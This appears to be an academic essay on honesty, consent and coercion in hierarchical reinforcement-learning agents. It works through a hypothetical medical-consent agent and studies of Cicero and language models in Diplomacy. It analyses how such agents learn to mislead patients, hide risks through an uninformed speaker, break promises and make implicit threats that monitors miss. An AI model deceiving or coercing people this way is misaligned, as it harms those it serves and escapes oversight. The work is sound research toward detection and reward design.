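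In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and decides whether to defend or retreat. A second player sees this decision but not the signaller's strength, then decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the other player attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, but would be attacked and get 1 if it retreated. By defending, it deceives the other player, who would have attacked if it had seen the weakness. The weak signaller also intends to prevent the attack, because it would retreat and get 3 if the other player were certain not to attack.

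For the consent agent, $\phi$ might be "the risk is 1%". A patient counts as believing this if they sign but would have refused on seeing the true figure of 4%. The definition counts the original misleading option as deceptive for patients whose decisions it changes. It doesn't count the version with equal effects, where the false statement doesn't influence patients' decisions. By the traditional definition the agent may still be lying to those patients, since a statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it. The behavioural definition is easier to apply to a machine, but it misses the lie in the same case where the option model doesn't record it.

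It also can't serve as a label on single steps, because each of its conditions depends on what someone would have done in other circumstances. Sahbane and colleagues use a procedure that takes both agents' policies and a reference policy known to be safe, and checks every possible setting of the chance variables. During training, a new policy replaces the old one only if it passes this check. They compared this with a method that cuts the causal link between the two agents' decisions. Both methods prevented deception in the first game. In the second game, the signaller could score only by giving the other player information, so the signaller learned nothing when the link was cut. A consent agent trained with the link cut would have no incentive to explain the operation. Both games last a single step, and checking every setting might become intractable in much larger games.

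### A planner that knows and a speaker that doesn't

The traditional definition of lying assumes that the speaker is also the one who disbelieves the statement. In a hierarchical agent, one component may make the statement while another disbelieves it.

Suppose the planner reads the patient's file and then chooses between two options. In the file option, the speaker (the component that talks to the patient) reads the file too and reports the risk it finds. In the leaflet option, the speaker has only the leaflet, which gives 1% for everyone. Each option takes 3 steps, and a patient signs with probability 0.9 after hearing 1% and 0.6 after hearing 4%. For a patient whose risk is 1%, both options are worth 6.561. For a patient whose risk is 4%, the leaflet option is still worth 6.561, but the file option is worth only 4.374. A planner that maximises reward therefore sends the uninformed speaker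 to the patients who most need to know their risk.

The speaker isn't lying, because it believes what it says, and the planner says nothing to the patient. A step label that compares each statement with the speaker's own information is therefore 0 at every step. The planner can learn this arrangement from the rewards alone, without any designer having planned it.

One could reply that the speaker is just the planner's tool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a person can lie through an intermediary that isn't a person, for example by giving a bank's cash machine false answers. The planner would then be the liar, but only if it intends the patient to believe the 1% figure. A planner that has only learned which option is worth more may not represent the patient's beliefs.

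The behavioural definition works better here, provided we treat the planner and speaker as one agent. If the agent uses the file option for low-risk patients, its choice depends on the true risk, so with a high-risk patient it doesn't act as though the risk were 1%. If the signature were guaranteed, it would be equally willing to use the file option. The high-risk patient who would have refused on seeing the true figure has a false belief, and all three conditions hold.

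The designer should compare each statement with all the information that any component had, which requires recording the planner's inputs when it chose the option. Some hierarchies have the opposite gap by design, because they hide the lower level's information from the higher level.

### Cicero

Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, also separated planning from talking. Seven players compete for territory, and each turn they negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once. Nothing binds them to what they have said. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) entered Cicero in 40 online games against 82 people, and it scored more than twice the human average. A planning module chose the moves and passed the language model an "intent", a set of moves for Cicero and the message's recipient. The language model then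 wrote a message to match the intent.

The intent for the current turn contained the move Cicero planned at that moment, a choice that Bakhtin and colleagues describe as maximising honesty. Experts rated 93% of the resulting messages as consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model given neither the plan nor the board. The team concluded that they had made the dialogue "largely honest and helpful".

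However, the link between plan and message had gaps. Cicero recomputed its plan every time it sent or received a message and played the latest version at the end of the turn, so an accurate message could be wrong a minute later. Its intents for future turns came from a model that imitated human players, so promises about those turns were based on a guess about what a person would do. A filter also removed messages that would have made the planned move less valuable, such as a warning to an opponent about a coming attack.

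Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game transcripts and rejected the claim that Cicero was honest. They say that to make an honest commitment, a speaker must mean it when making it and then keep it. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would help if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced. Park and colleagues argue that this wasn't a later change of plan, because Cicero made the plan with Germany before it made the promise to England. In another game it explained a ten-minute outage by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues selected these examples, so the examples show that Cicero could deceive but not how often it did.

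In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure that in 24 further games. They logged Cicero's intents, asked the human players to enter their planned moves before each negotiation, and used software to compare messages with final moves. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people. People did so in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other. Yet the players thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people.

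Both measurements are weak. Only about half of the messages the software flagged were broken commitments, and the players correctly identified just five of the lies that people told each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues also count an unannounced change of plan as deception, although it isn't a lie by the traditional definition. They count it even if the player meant no harm, because the listener may still be relying on the old plan.

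In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) applied Ward and colleagues' definition of deception to Cicero and judged it deceptive whatever its designers intended. They did so mainly because its filter let friendly messages through and blocked those that would have revealed a hostile plan. A label on each message Cicero sent could not capture this, because the evidence is in the blocked messages.

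Later language models have also broken promises in Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports average rates from 35% to 51% of promises, as judged by other language models. These rates aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of messages.

Distinguishing a planned lie from a change of mind requires knowing what the agent planned when it spoke. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, in groups of five playing the same game for ten rounds. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time, and in over 90% of those cases the private plan already included the deviation. In a game where one player has to make a sacrifice for everyone's benefit, only 4.5% of its broken announcements were planned in this way. Someone who saw only the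 announcements and actions could not have told the two patterns apart. However, the private plan is itself generated text, and Shi and colleagues warn that it may not reflect the process that produced the action.

### Agreement before an option starts

Consent has to be informed and voluntary, as the medical guidance says. It also has to be specific, so that agreeing to one procedure doesn't authorise another, and the patient has to be able to withdraw it.

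The Diplomacy experiments illustrate the last two. Users of the website where Cicero played were told that the site had taken part in AI research and that some kinds of game allowed AI players. But Bakhtin and colleagues didn't tell Cicero's opponents that their particular game included an AI until the research ended. Wongkamjan and colleagues told their players beforehand that a computer would take part and let them withdraw at any time.

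An option's initiation set is an obvious place to check for consent. Suppose the agent also has an option for preparing the patient for the operation. If the designer includes only states with a signed form in that option's initiation set, the planner can't start the preparation without a signature, however much reward that would bring.

But the agent checks the initiation set only at the start. Suppose the preparation takes six steps, and after each one a patient who still consents has a 5% chance of changing their mind. By the time the sixth step begins, the patient has withdrawn with probability $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. An inner policy that doesn't register the withdrawal carries on. The agent has to record a change of mind at the step where it happens, and the option then has to stop or do something else.

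Later steps can also go beyond what the patient agreed to. The form might cover a blood test and a sedative, while the fourth step of the option takes a tissue sample for research. The entry "signed" is still true then. If the state lists the procedures the patient accepted, a step label can mark any step that isn't on the list.

The check at the start also gives the planner a reason to make its condition true. If the preparation leads to a reward and requires a signature, the misleading option is a good way to get the signature, and "signed" is true afterwards whether or not the person was misled. The initiation set should therefore also require that the monitors for the earlier conversation show no violation. This works only if the monitors' values persist after the signature option ends.

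The patient's understanding is harder to record because it is a fact about the patient's mind. The agent can ask the patient to explain the operation in their own words and record whether the explanation was correct. Suppose 80% of patients understand the operation, and 95% of those who understand it pass this test, as do 30% of those who don't. Then about 7% of the patients who pass don't understand what they are agreeing to, and a monitor that treats a pass as understanding will misclassify them even if it records every test result correctly.

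### Threats that the agent never carries out

Whether a patient signs voluntarily depends partly on what the patient expects to happen after a refusal. Most recent philosophical work on this starts from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), whose conditions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out in simplified form. Applied to the signature, the agent coerces the patient if:

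- the agent aims to keep the patient from refusing;
- it communicates that, if the patient refuses, it will bring about some consequence that makes refusing less desirable than signing;
- the patient finds this credible;
- the patient doesn't refuse;
- part of the patient's reason is to make the consequence less likely.

By this definition, a threat that fails isn't coercion. Most philosophers seem to agree, but whether a threat works may depend only on the patient's mood that day, and some writers call the attempt "coercive" either way. Their usage is more useful to a hospital, which is unlikely to excuse a threat just because the patient resisted it.

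Threats and offers have the same logical form. Suppose the agent says that the patient will keep a place on the waiting list if they sign and lose it if they refuse. This proposal contains two conditional statements, and the patient's decision triggers only one of them. The proposal is a threat if the outcome the patient likes less, here losing the place, is worse than a baseline.

Nozick's baseline is the normal or expected course of events, which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. His example is a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain thing. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. The same is true for a hospital that routinely drops patients who refuse to sign. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient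 prefers, which makes both proposals threats.

Later writers have proposed other baselines. Alan Wertheimer defines a threat as a proposal that would leave people worse off than they ought to be, and he thinks it coerces them only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. David Zimmerman argues that even an offer can coerce if the person making it actively blocks a better alternative, as the agent would by hiding a referral to another hospital. Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events at all. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, gives the example of a merchant who raises prices, which leaves customers worse off than before but is only a poorer offer.

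If refusing is the outcome the patient likes less, one has to compare the baseline, whichever one chooses, with what the agent would do after a refusal. When a threat succeeds, the patient doesn't refuse, so the agent never carries it out. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a forum post on a book by the economist Thomas Schelling, contrasts this with a promise, which its maker has to keep if it works.

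Suppose two inner policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, both explain the operation accurately and ask politely for a signature. After a refusal, $\pi_1$ notes it and says goodbye, while $\pi_2$ delays the patient's pain relief, as people on the ward have learned. The policies differ only after a refusal:

$$\pi_1(s,\cdot) = \pi_2(s,\cdot) \text{ before a refusal}, \qquad \pi_1(\text{refused},\cdot) \neq \pi_2(\text{refused},\cdot)$$

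A frightened patient who signs under $\pi_2$ can produce the same transcript as a willing patient who signs under $\pi_1$. Adding the history to the state doesn't help a monitor tell them apart, because the monitor depends only on the history and the two histories are the same. A hidden lie is different, because the complete history contains the false statement.

If enough patients come through the ward, some will refuse, and the records will show what the agent does in response. But the better the threat works, the fewer patients refuse. If 2% refuse, an inspector who reads the records of 50 patients has a 36% chance of finding no refusals.

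The signature option stops when the patient refuses, so the relevant behaviour may not be in the inner policy either. If the planner then chooses an option that sends the patient home untreated, the inspector has to look at the planner's policy in the state "refused".

The pressure on a patient to sign depends on the difference between the probability that the agent delays pain relief after a refusal and the probability that it does so after a signature. An agent that delays relief for everyone treats patients badly, but it gives them no extra reason to sign. A single conversation ends in either a refusal or a signature, so it can't show how the agent behaves after each.

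### Threats, warnings and bluffs

People who make threats usually say so. Nozick's conditions for coercion require the agent to communicate what it will do, and a label can mark the sentence "If you refuse, I will take you off the list" at the step where the agent says it. It may not matter whether the agent would carry out the threat, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who bluffs is still using the same technique. Someone who inspected only what a bluffing agent does after a refusal would find nothing wrong, so a step label can be the better safeguard against open threats.

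Coercion can also work through implicit threats, according to *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on the moral failures of AI systems. In the pain-relief example, the agent says nothing more threatening than "please sign here", but its reputation makes the request a threat.

Even a spoken sentence can be ambiguous. Suppose the agent says, "If you don't sign today, you will lose your place on the list." If the hospital's booking system automatically drops patients who haven't signed, this is a warning, and the patient needs to hear it. If the agent itself would remove the patient, it is a threat. If nobody would, the sentence is false, and the agent is either bluffing or mistaken, depending on what it believes. If the patient signs, the conversation may read the same in all of these cases. To tell a warning from a threat, the inspector has to find out what the agent and the booking system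 would have done if the patient had refused. Labeling the sentence the same way every time would either penalize the agent for telling patients about a real deadline or let threats through.

Philosophers disagree about whether the victim or the coercer matters more in judging coercion. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* separates accounts based on how a threat changes the victim's situation from accounts based on the coercer. The inspector needs to know what the patient feared if the victim's perception counts, while the agent's policy and its power over the patient matter more if the coercer's conduct counts. The transcript may leave out any of these.

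One can at least inspect a policy in ways that one can't inspect a person. If the policy is a table, one can look up the row for "refused". If it is a neural network, one can simulate a refusal and see what it does. This can take many trials because the policy's choices may be random. For example, a policy that retaliates after 5% of refusals has about an 8% chance of never retaliating in 50 simulated refusals.

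*The Point of No Return* (2026) similarly uses repeated sampling to find where a language model commits to deception. It samples 50 continuations from each of several points in the model's reasoning and counts a shift of more than 0.3 as a turning point. Simulated refusals would use the same idea to explore what an agent might have done. However, a policy may treat a real patient differently from a simulated one. If almost nobody refused during training, training may also not have shaped what the policy does after a refusal.

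The table sets out what each kind of information can contribute for the three values.

| Value | Step label | Monitor | Other party's state of mind | Inspection of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Catches statements that contradict what the agent knew, if the state includes the knowledge of every component | Catches omissions from a fixed list, and broken promises | Needed to tell whether a true statement misled the patient, but not whether the agent lied | Needed to find a planner that prefers uninformed speakers, and to apply the behavioural definition of deception |
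| Consent | Catches steps outside the agreed scope, if the state includes that scope | Tracks agreement, its scope and any withdrawal the patient expresses | Needed for understanding and voluntariness | Needed to check that a withdrawal would change what the agent does, and that refusing was a real choice |
| Non-coercion | Catches open threats, but may confuse them with warnings | Catches repeated pressure, but not what would have followed a refusal | Needed to tell whether the patient believed a threat and signed because of it | Needed to find out what the agent would have done after a refusal |

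## How subgoal rewards shape behaviour inside an option

An inspector who finds that an option misleads patients will want to know why. If an engineer wrote the inner policy by hand, the reason is in the code. But inner policies are often trained by reinforcement learning, and then their behaviour depends on the reward the designer used in training, which may differ from the reward the planner maximises.

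### Reward on the way and reward at the end

In their 1999 paper, Sutton and colleagues proposed training an inner policy on a subgoal. The designer picks a set of states in which the option must end and gives each of them a number $g(s)$, which says how desirable it is to end there. The inner policy then learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^k g(s_{t+k})\big],$$

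which is the ordinary reward on the way plus the subgoal value of the end state. Ordinary Q-learning can do this one step at a time. After each action, it moves the estimate for that action towards $r + \gamma \max_a Q_g(s',a)$ if the option continues in $s'$, and towards $r + \gamma g(s')$ if the option ends there.

Suppose the signature option has a subgoal value of 10 for "signed" and 0 for "refused", a false statement incurs a penalty of 4, and the inner policy decides at the first step whether to be candid or misleading. With the earlier figures, being candid is worth 4.374 and misleading the patient is worth $7.29 - 4 = 3.29$, so the inner policy learns to be candid. The same training would also correct the mixed option, which misled half its patients.

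This fix works only while the subgoal value is below about 13.7. If the designer sets $g(\text{signed})$ to 20 to make the agent try harder, being candid is worth 8.748 and misleading the patient is worth 10.58, so the inner policy lies even though the penalty for a false statement hasn't changed.

Many designers leave out the ordinary reward altogether, so that only the target counts. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, say that most earlier work did this. Even the demonstration in the 1999 paper doesn't test the first part of the formula, because every ordinary reward was zero. The agent learned the hallway options of the four-room gridworld from a subgoal value of 1 for the target hallway and 0 for everywhere else outside the room.

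When the inner policy of the signature option is trained without the ordinary reward, misleading patients is worth $0.729\,g$ and not misleading them is worth $0.4374\,g$, so the policy misleads them for any positive $g$. No penalty for lying, however large, would change this, because the training leaves the penalty out.

### A field between the start and the hallway

Sutton, Machado and colleagues show the effect in a gridworld with two rooms connected only by a one-cell hallway. The agent starts in one room, and the goal is in the other. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Between the start and the hallway lies a field in which every step gives a reward of $-1$, and all other steps give 0. The discount factor is 0.99. The best route goes around the field and has a discounted return of $0.99^{17}$, or about 0.843.

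Two options learned to reach the hallway from different rewards. The *shortest-path* option learned from a reward of $-1$ per step in every cell, so it goes straight through the field. The *reward-respecting* option learned from the ordinary reward plus a bonus for stopping in the hallway, and it goes around it.

They then gave a planner accurate models of the four primitive actions and one of the two options. The planner eventually found the best route with either option. It found it much faster with the reward-respecting option than with primitive actions alone, but more slowly with the shortest-path option. The shortest-path option may have slowed planning because a fifth choice in every state requires more computation, or because a path through the field is rarely part of a good plan.

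The planner with the bad option still did well in the end because it could walk around the field one cell at a time instead of using the option. If it had only the shortest-path option for leaving the first room, every route to the goal would have a negative total reward. Even a single step in the field gives a reward of −1, which outweighs the later, slightly discounted reward of 1 at the goal. The planner's accurate model of the option would predict this loss, but the best it could do would be to stay where it was.

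The consent agent without primitive actions is in a similar position, except that running the option still has positive value. An option trained only on the target misleads everyone, but its value is 3.29 when the planner counts the penalty of 4, so the planner runs it with every patient. As with the mixed option, raising the penalty can only make the planner stop asking for signatures, which happens once the penalty exceeds 7.29.

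### How large the bonus should be

Restoring the ordinary reward is only half of the remedy, as the subgoal value of 20 showed. In the reward-respecting method, the value of stopping in state $s$ is

$$z(s) = \hat v(s) + (\bar w_i - w_i)\,x_i(s).$$

Here $\hat v(s)$ is the current estimate of the state's value in the main task, and $x_i(s)$ is the feature the option is supposed to attain, in this case 1 in the hallway and 0 elsewhere. The feature's current weight in the estimate is $w_i$, and the bonus weight $\bar w_i$ is a deliberately optimistic version of it. The optimism is necessary because if stopping were worth exactly its value in the main task, the option would only learn the main task again.

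Sutton, Machado and colleagues tried bonus weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. At 1 the option goes around the field, at 100 it takes the shortest path through it, and at 10 its behaviour is in between. The field's penalty is the same in all four cases. So a designer who penalises false statements still has to check that the bonus for a signature doesn't outweigh the penalty.

They also compared four ways of making options in a larger world with four rooms and unreliable moves. Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, options based on the layout of the rooms, and options from option-critic, a method that trains on the main task's reward and uses no subgoals. They suggest that option-critic did worst, even though it never ignores the ordinary reward, because it learned accurate values only in the states its options were likely to visit, and the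 planner needed values everywhere. A consent agent trained this way mostly on cooperative patients might likewise learn very little about what to say to a reluctant one.

### Feudal managers and workers

In some hierarchies, separating the levels is the point of the design. Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, built a hierarchy of managers, each of which sets tasks for a sub-manager below it. Only the lowest level acts in the world. With two levels, the manager corresponds to the planner and the sub-manager, often called a worker, to the inner policy. They gave the system two principles:

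- *Reward hiding*: a manager rewards its sub-manager for completing the task it set, whether or not that helps with the manager's own task. A sub-manager that fails gets nothing, even if its failure happens to serve the manager's purpose.
- *Information hiding*: a manager knows the state of the system only in as much detail as its own choices require. A sub-manager doesn't know what task its manager is working on, and the levels above don't know what choices were made below them.

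*Reinforcement Learning* describes the first principle more starkly, as a rule that only the top-level manager gets to see the environment's reward.

Both principles make learning easier. A worker can become good at its tasks before the top-level goal has ever been reached, and even when its manager was wrong to set them. Each level also has fewer states to learn about. Dayan and Hinton tested the system in a maze of 32 by 32 squares, in which each manager's area divides into four smaller ones. The feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, because it wasted many moves that didn't carry out the managers' orders, but later it found the goal much faster. The pattern was similar after they moved the goal. They warn that they made little effort to tune either system.

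Reward hiding is a problem for a manner constraint if the task is simply "get the signature", because a worker that lies and gets the signature earns its full reward, while a candid worker whose patient refuses earns nothing. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, a manager learned only from occasions when the levels below had done what it ordered. They call this learning from the "honest labour" of sub-managers, but "honest" here means obedient, which includes a worker that obtains the signature by lying.

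Information hiding needn't hide the drawback of a misleading option from the manager. Dayan and Hinton say that managers need some measure of what it took the system to complete a task, which in the maze was the length of the path. By that measure the misleading option looks better than the candid one, because it takes 2 steps instead of 3. If the measure included a penalty for false statements, the manager would learn that collecting signatures scores badly. But a maze manager can only choose which task to set, so it could respond only by asking for fewer signatures.

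Hiding the reward can also protect the patient. Suppose the manager splits the job in two, and the worker that explains the operation gets its reward when the patient can describe the risks correctly. That worker gains nothing from a signature, so it has no reason to understate the risks. An agent trained on the whole task would have a reason to understate them at every step. Whether reward hiding helps or harms depends on what the manager asks for. Klissarov and colleagues point out that in feudal methods each level tells the next what to achieve but not how.

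*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) softens the principle. Its worker maximises $R + \alpha R^I$, where $R$ is the return from the environment, $R^I$ is the return from following the manager's goal, and $\alpha$ is the weight on $R^I$. Suppose the consent agent's worker gets a goal reward of 1 for a signature, the penalty of 4 for a false statement, and the later return of 10. A candid conversation is then worth $4.374 + 0.4374\alpha$ and a misleading one $3.29 + 0.729\alpha$, so the worker stays candid as long as $\alpha$ is below about 3.7.

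### MAXQ and the nearest door

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000), a programmer divides the task into subtasks, which can have subtasks of their own. Each subtask has a rule for when it ends, a set of actions it may use and a *pseudo-reward* for each end state. Its inner policy maximises the sum of the ordinary reward and the pseudo-reward, so a penalty for lying counts inside the option.

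The agent also keeps two sets of value estimates. One includes the pseudo-reward, and only the subtask uses it, to choose its actions. The other, which Dietterich calls "uncontaminated", leaves out the pseudo-reward and is passed up to the parent task. The planner therefore doesn't count the bonus for reaching a subgoal as reward the agent has earned.

But the pseudo-reward can still outweigh the penalty inside the subtask. In practice Dietterich gave goal states a pseudo-reward of 0 and all other end states a large negative one, such as $-100$, so that reaching the goal would always be better. Suppose a programmer does this for the signature option, with a refusal as the bad ending and no discounting. If a candid conversation ends in refusal 40% of the time, its expected pseudo-reward is $-40$. If a misleading one ends in refusal 10% of the time, its expected pseudo-reward is $-10$, from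 which the penalty for the false statement is subtracted. The inner policy therefore selects the false statement unless the penalty is more than 30. With a penalty of 4, it still selects the false statement, even though the planner has accurate information that each run loses 4 in penalties.

MAXQ is designed to achieve *recursive optimality*, Dietterich's term for when each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. This is weaker than *hierarchical optimality*, in which the policies together collect as much reward as the hierarchy allows. In his example, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and then reach a goal in the next room. Each move has a reward of -1. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower door. If both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0, the robot leaves by whichever door is nearer. If the lower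 door is nearer by one move, the robot saves that move inside the room but needs four more moves to reach the goal after leaving.

Suppose the designer has written the history into the state, as advised earlier, so the option can end in "signed, informed" or "signed, misled", which the planner values at 10 and 6. A candid conversation gets a signature with probability 0.6, and a misleading one with probability 0.9. If both signed states count as reaching the goal, with a pseudo-reward of 0, and a refusal gets $-100$, the inner policy learns to mislead the patient, because misleading gets more signatures and the pseudo-reward ignores the recorded lie. If the pseudo-rewards are 10 for "signed, informed", 6 for "signed, misled" and 0 for a refusal, a candid conversation is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ and a misleading one $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, so the inner policy learns to be candid even without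 a separate penalty for lying.

Dietterich shows that the robot would also choose the correct door if the programmer guessed the right value for each door. An algorithm can improve the guesses, but it has to solve the whole hierarchical problem repeatedly, which may take as long as solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

Under recursive optimality, a subtask may also have several equally good policies that lead to different end states, and the parent task's problem then depends on which one the subtask adopts. MAXQ breaks these ties by ranking the actions in an arbitrary fixed order and choosing the earliest of the tied actions. In the equal-effects version of the consent example, where lying brings no advantage or disadvantage, a designer could put the candid statements first in the order so that the inner policy chooses them. This safeguard is simple, but any gain from lying,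 however small, would override it.

### Details that a subtask may ignore

Dietterich accepts the weaker kind of optimality because it lets the agent learn each subtask without considering the reason for running it. Several parent tasks can then share one subtask, and the agent can ignore any part of the state that doesn't affect the subtask it is learning.

His main example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid that has to fetch a passenger from one of four places and deliver them to another. Ordinary Q-learning stores 3,000 values. MAXQ needs 14,000 if every subtask uses the full state, but only 632 if each subtask ignores the parts of the state it doesn't need. Most of the reduction comes from navigation. How to drive to a given place doesn't depend on where the passenger is or wants to go, so the navigation subtask needs 400 values instead of 8,000.

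The navigation subtask ignores, among other things, whether the passenger is in the taxi. Suppose the taxi company wants its taxis to drive gently with a passenger on board. The subtask uses the same policy with or without a passenger, so the taxi must drive gently all the time or not at all.

Dietterich's conditions for safe abstraction would have prevented this if the company had put the request into the reward. They allow a subtask to ignore a variable only if the variable affects neither the reward nor the relevant part of what happens next. A penalty for sharp turns with a passenger on board would make the passenger's presence relevant, and the navigation subtask would then need 800 values, still a tenth of the original number. If rough driving is not penalised, the conditions allow the programmer to drop the variable, and every theorem about MAXQ still holds.

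### A separate reward for each level

The taxi company's request depends on why the taxi is driving. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, propose rewards that can express this. They write one reward for each level:

- The low-level reward $r_L(s,o,a)$ depends on the state, the option that is running and the primitive action. It covers how the agent carries out a subtask.
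- The high-level reward $r_H(o^-,s,o)$ depends on the previous option $o^-$, the state and the option the planner picks next. It covers which subtasks the agent does and in what order.

The designer adds a term for how the agent carries out a subtask to the pseudo-reward for completing that subtask, and a term for the order of subtasks to the ordinary task reward. An agent that obtains consent could then lose pseudo-reward for giving a brief answer while explaining the risks, but not while booking an appointment. It could also lose task reward for asking for a signature straight after the greeting.

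Qian and colleagues prove that this pair of rewards can express requirements that a flat reward $r(s,a)$ can't. Suppose two different options can leave the agent in the same state, and the designer wants a different follow-up after each. The flat reward is the same in both cases, so it can't favour the right follow-up in each, but $r_H$ can because it depends on the previous option. Similarly, the low-level reward can express requirements that depend on which option is running, which a flat reward can't do because it ignores the option.

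They tested the idea in three simulated worlds. In Rescue World, an agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on the other and avoid hazardous areas while carrying them. In iTHOR, a simulated household, it had to alternate between apples and eggs and keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. In Kitchen, it had to chop salad ingredients in a given order. GPT-4o wrote the reward functions from plain-English descriptions, with 24 attempts for each method in each world. The table gives the percentage of policies with the highest possible score on each requirement. For the GPT-4o columns, it includes only policies that completed the task.

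| Requirement | GPT-4o, flat | GPT-4o, two-level | Expert, flat | Expert, two-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World, order | 12.5 | 76.9 | 0 | 100 |
| Rescue World, hazards | 62.5 | 76.9 | 80 | 80 |
| iTHOR, order | 0 | 87.5 | 0 | 100 |
| iTHOR, stool | 0 | 75.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Kitchen, order | 10.0 | 92.9 | 100 | 100 |

The groups are small. In Kitchen, for instance, the figures amount to 13 of 14 policies against 1 of 10.

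Thirty people also watched videos from Rescue World and Kitchen, without knowing which method had produced them, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agent followed its instructions. In Rescue World they gave the two-level agents 4.76 for order and the flat ones 2.42. The ratings for avoiding hazards were similar. In Kitchen they gave the two-level agents 4.47 for order and the flat ones 1.70.

The large differences between flat and two-level rewards are mostly in requirements about order. Flat rewards written by experts did as well as two-level ones on the two requirements about the manner of execution, hazards and the stool. In the stool task, this was partly because the score didn't penalize excess caution. The flat reward made the agent avoid the stool on every trip, including those with apples, much like a taxi that always drives gently. Many constraints can be applied in every option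 without causing problems; a hospital, for example, would be unlikely to object to an agent that never lies.

GPT-4o did much worse with the flat reward for the stool. Its code penalized the agent for being near the stool only when the agent picked up or put down an egg, so the agent didn't learn to avoid the stool along the way.

### A flat reward that may depend on the option

The proof and most of the experiments compare two rewards that depend on different information, so the advantage may not come from having two levels. If the flat reward can also depend on the running option, it has the form $r(s,o,a)$, the same as the low-level reward, and the second half of the proof no longer applies. The first half still applies, because two runs of the same option in the same state can come after different options. Adding the previous option to the state, much as a reward machine adds a memory,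 removes that difference too.

In fact a single reward can then do the work of both. Let $r_L$ and $r_H$ be the complete rewards at the two levels, and let $L^o(s)$ be the expected discounted total of $r_L$ over a run of the trained option. Define a single reward that equals $r_L(s,o,a)$ at every step and, on the option's first step, add

$$r_H(o^-,s,o) - L^o(s).$$

The extra term in the reward doesn't depend on what the inner policy does, so training the option on this reward produces the same inner policy as before. The planner's total for the option is $L^o(s) + r_H - L^o(s) = r_H$, so the planner makes the same choices too. The greater expressiveness in the proof therefore comes from the extra information.

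Two-level rewards could still have a practical advantage, because a flat reward may be possible to write but hard to get right. In Kitchen, a flat reward is sufficient in principle, and the experts' version worked perfectly, but only one of GPT-4o's did. A flat reward had to detect from coordinates whether the agent was chopping an onion, while the two-level version could refer to an option called "chop onion". A flat reward that could refer to the running option would presumably have narrowed that gap, but Qian and colleagues didn't test one.

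The two-level design needs care with a constraint like honesty, because the high-level reward depends only on the option immediately before. If the agent explains the risks, fetches a glass of water and then asks for the signature, the previous option is "fetch water", so enforcing a rule that the explanation must come first still requires a monitor.

Penalties in the low-level reward also aren't automatically included in the planner's reward. In the flat version, the planner's reward for an option includes every penalty incurred while the option runs. In the two-level version, it includes only the task reward and whatever the designer added to the high-level reward. If the misleading option is the only one available and the penalty of 4 is only in the low-level reward, the planner assigns that option a value of 7.29 instead of 3.29. The designer therefore has to include the penalty for the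 lie in both rewards.

Finally, Qian and colleagues discard any low-level policy that doesn't complete its subtask well enough, as measured by the pseudo-reward alone. This keeps out rewards that stop the agent from working. But a threshold of 80% success for the signature option would reject the candid policy, which succeeds with 60% of patients, and keep the misleading one.

### When good manners become the goal

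So far the designer has penalized bad conduct. The designer can also reward good conduct directly, for example by giving the agent a reward for every step it spends explaining the operation, but this introduces a different risk.

Suppose the agent earns $b$ for each such step. The candid option explains for two steps and asks on the third, so it is worth $1.9b + 4.374$. Explaining forever is worth $10b$, which is more once $b$ exceeds 0.54. The designer wanted explanations because they lead to an informed decision, but the agent now has a reason to prevent the patient from making one.

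Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse this kind of mistake. They distinguish the reward of a state, which is how good it is to be there, from its value, which includes everything good that it leads to. A reward function *conflates* the two if it is a mixture of both, up to shifting and scaling:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

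Here $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value under the best policy and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation.

The example has three states. The ordinary state has reward 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. Leaving takes the agent to an intermediate state with reward $-1$, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward $M$, and the agent then returns to the ordinary state. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves on completes a round in about 102 steps and earns 99, an average of 0.97 per step.

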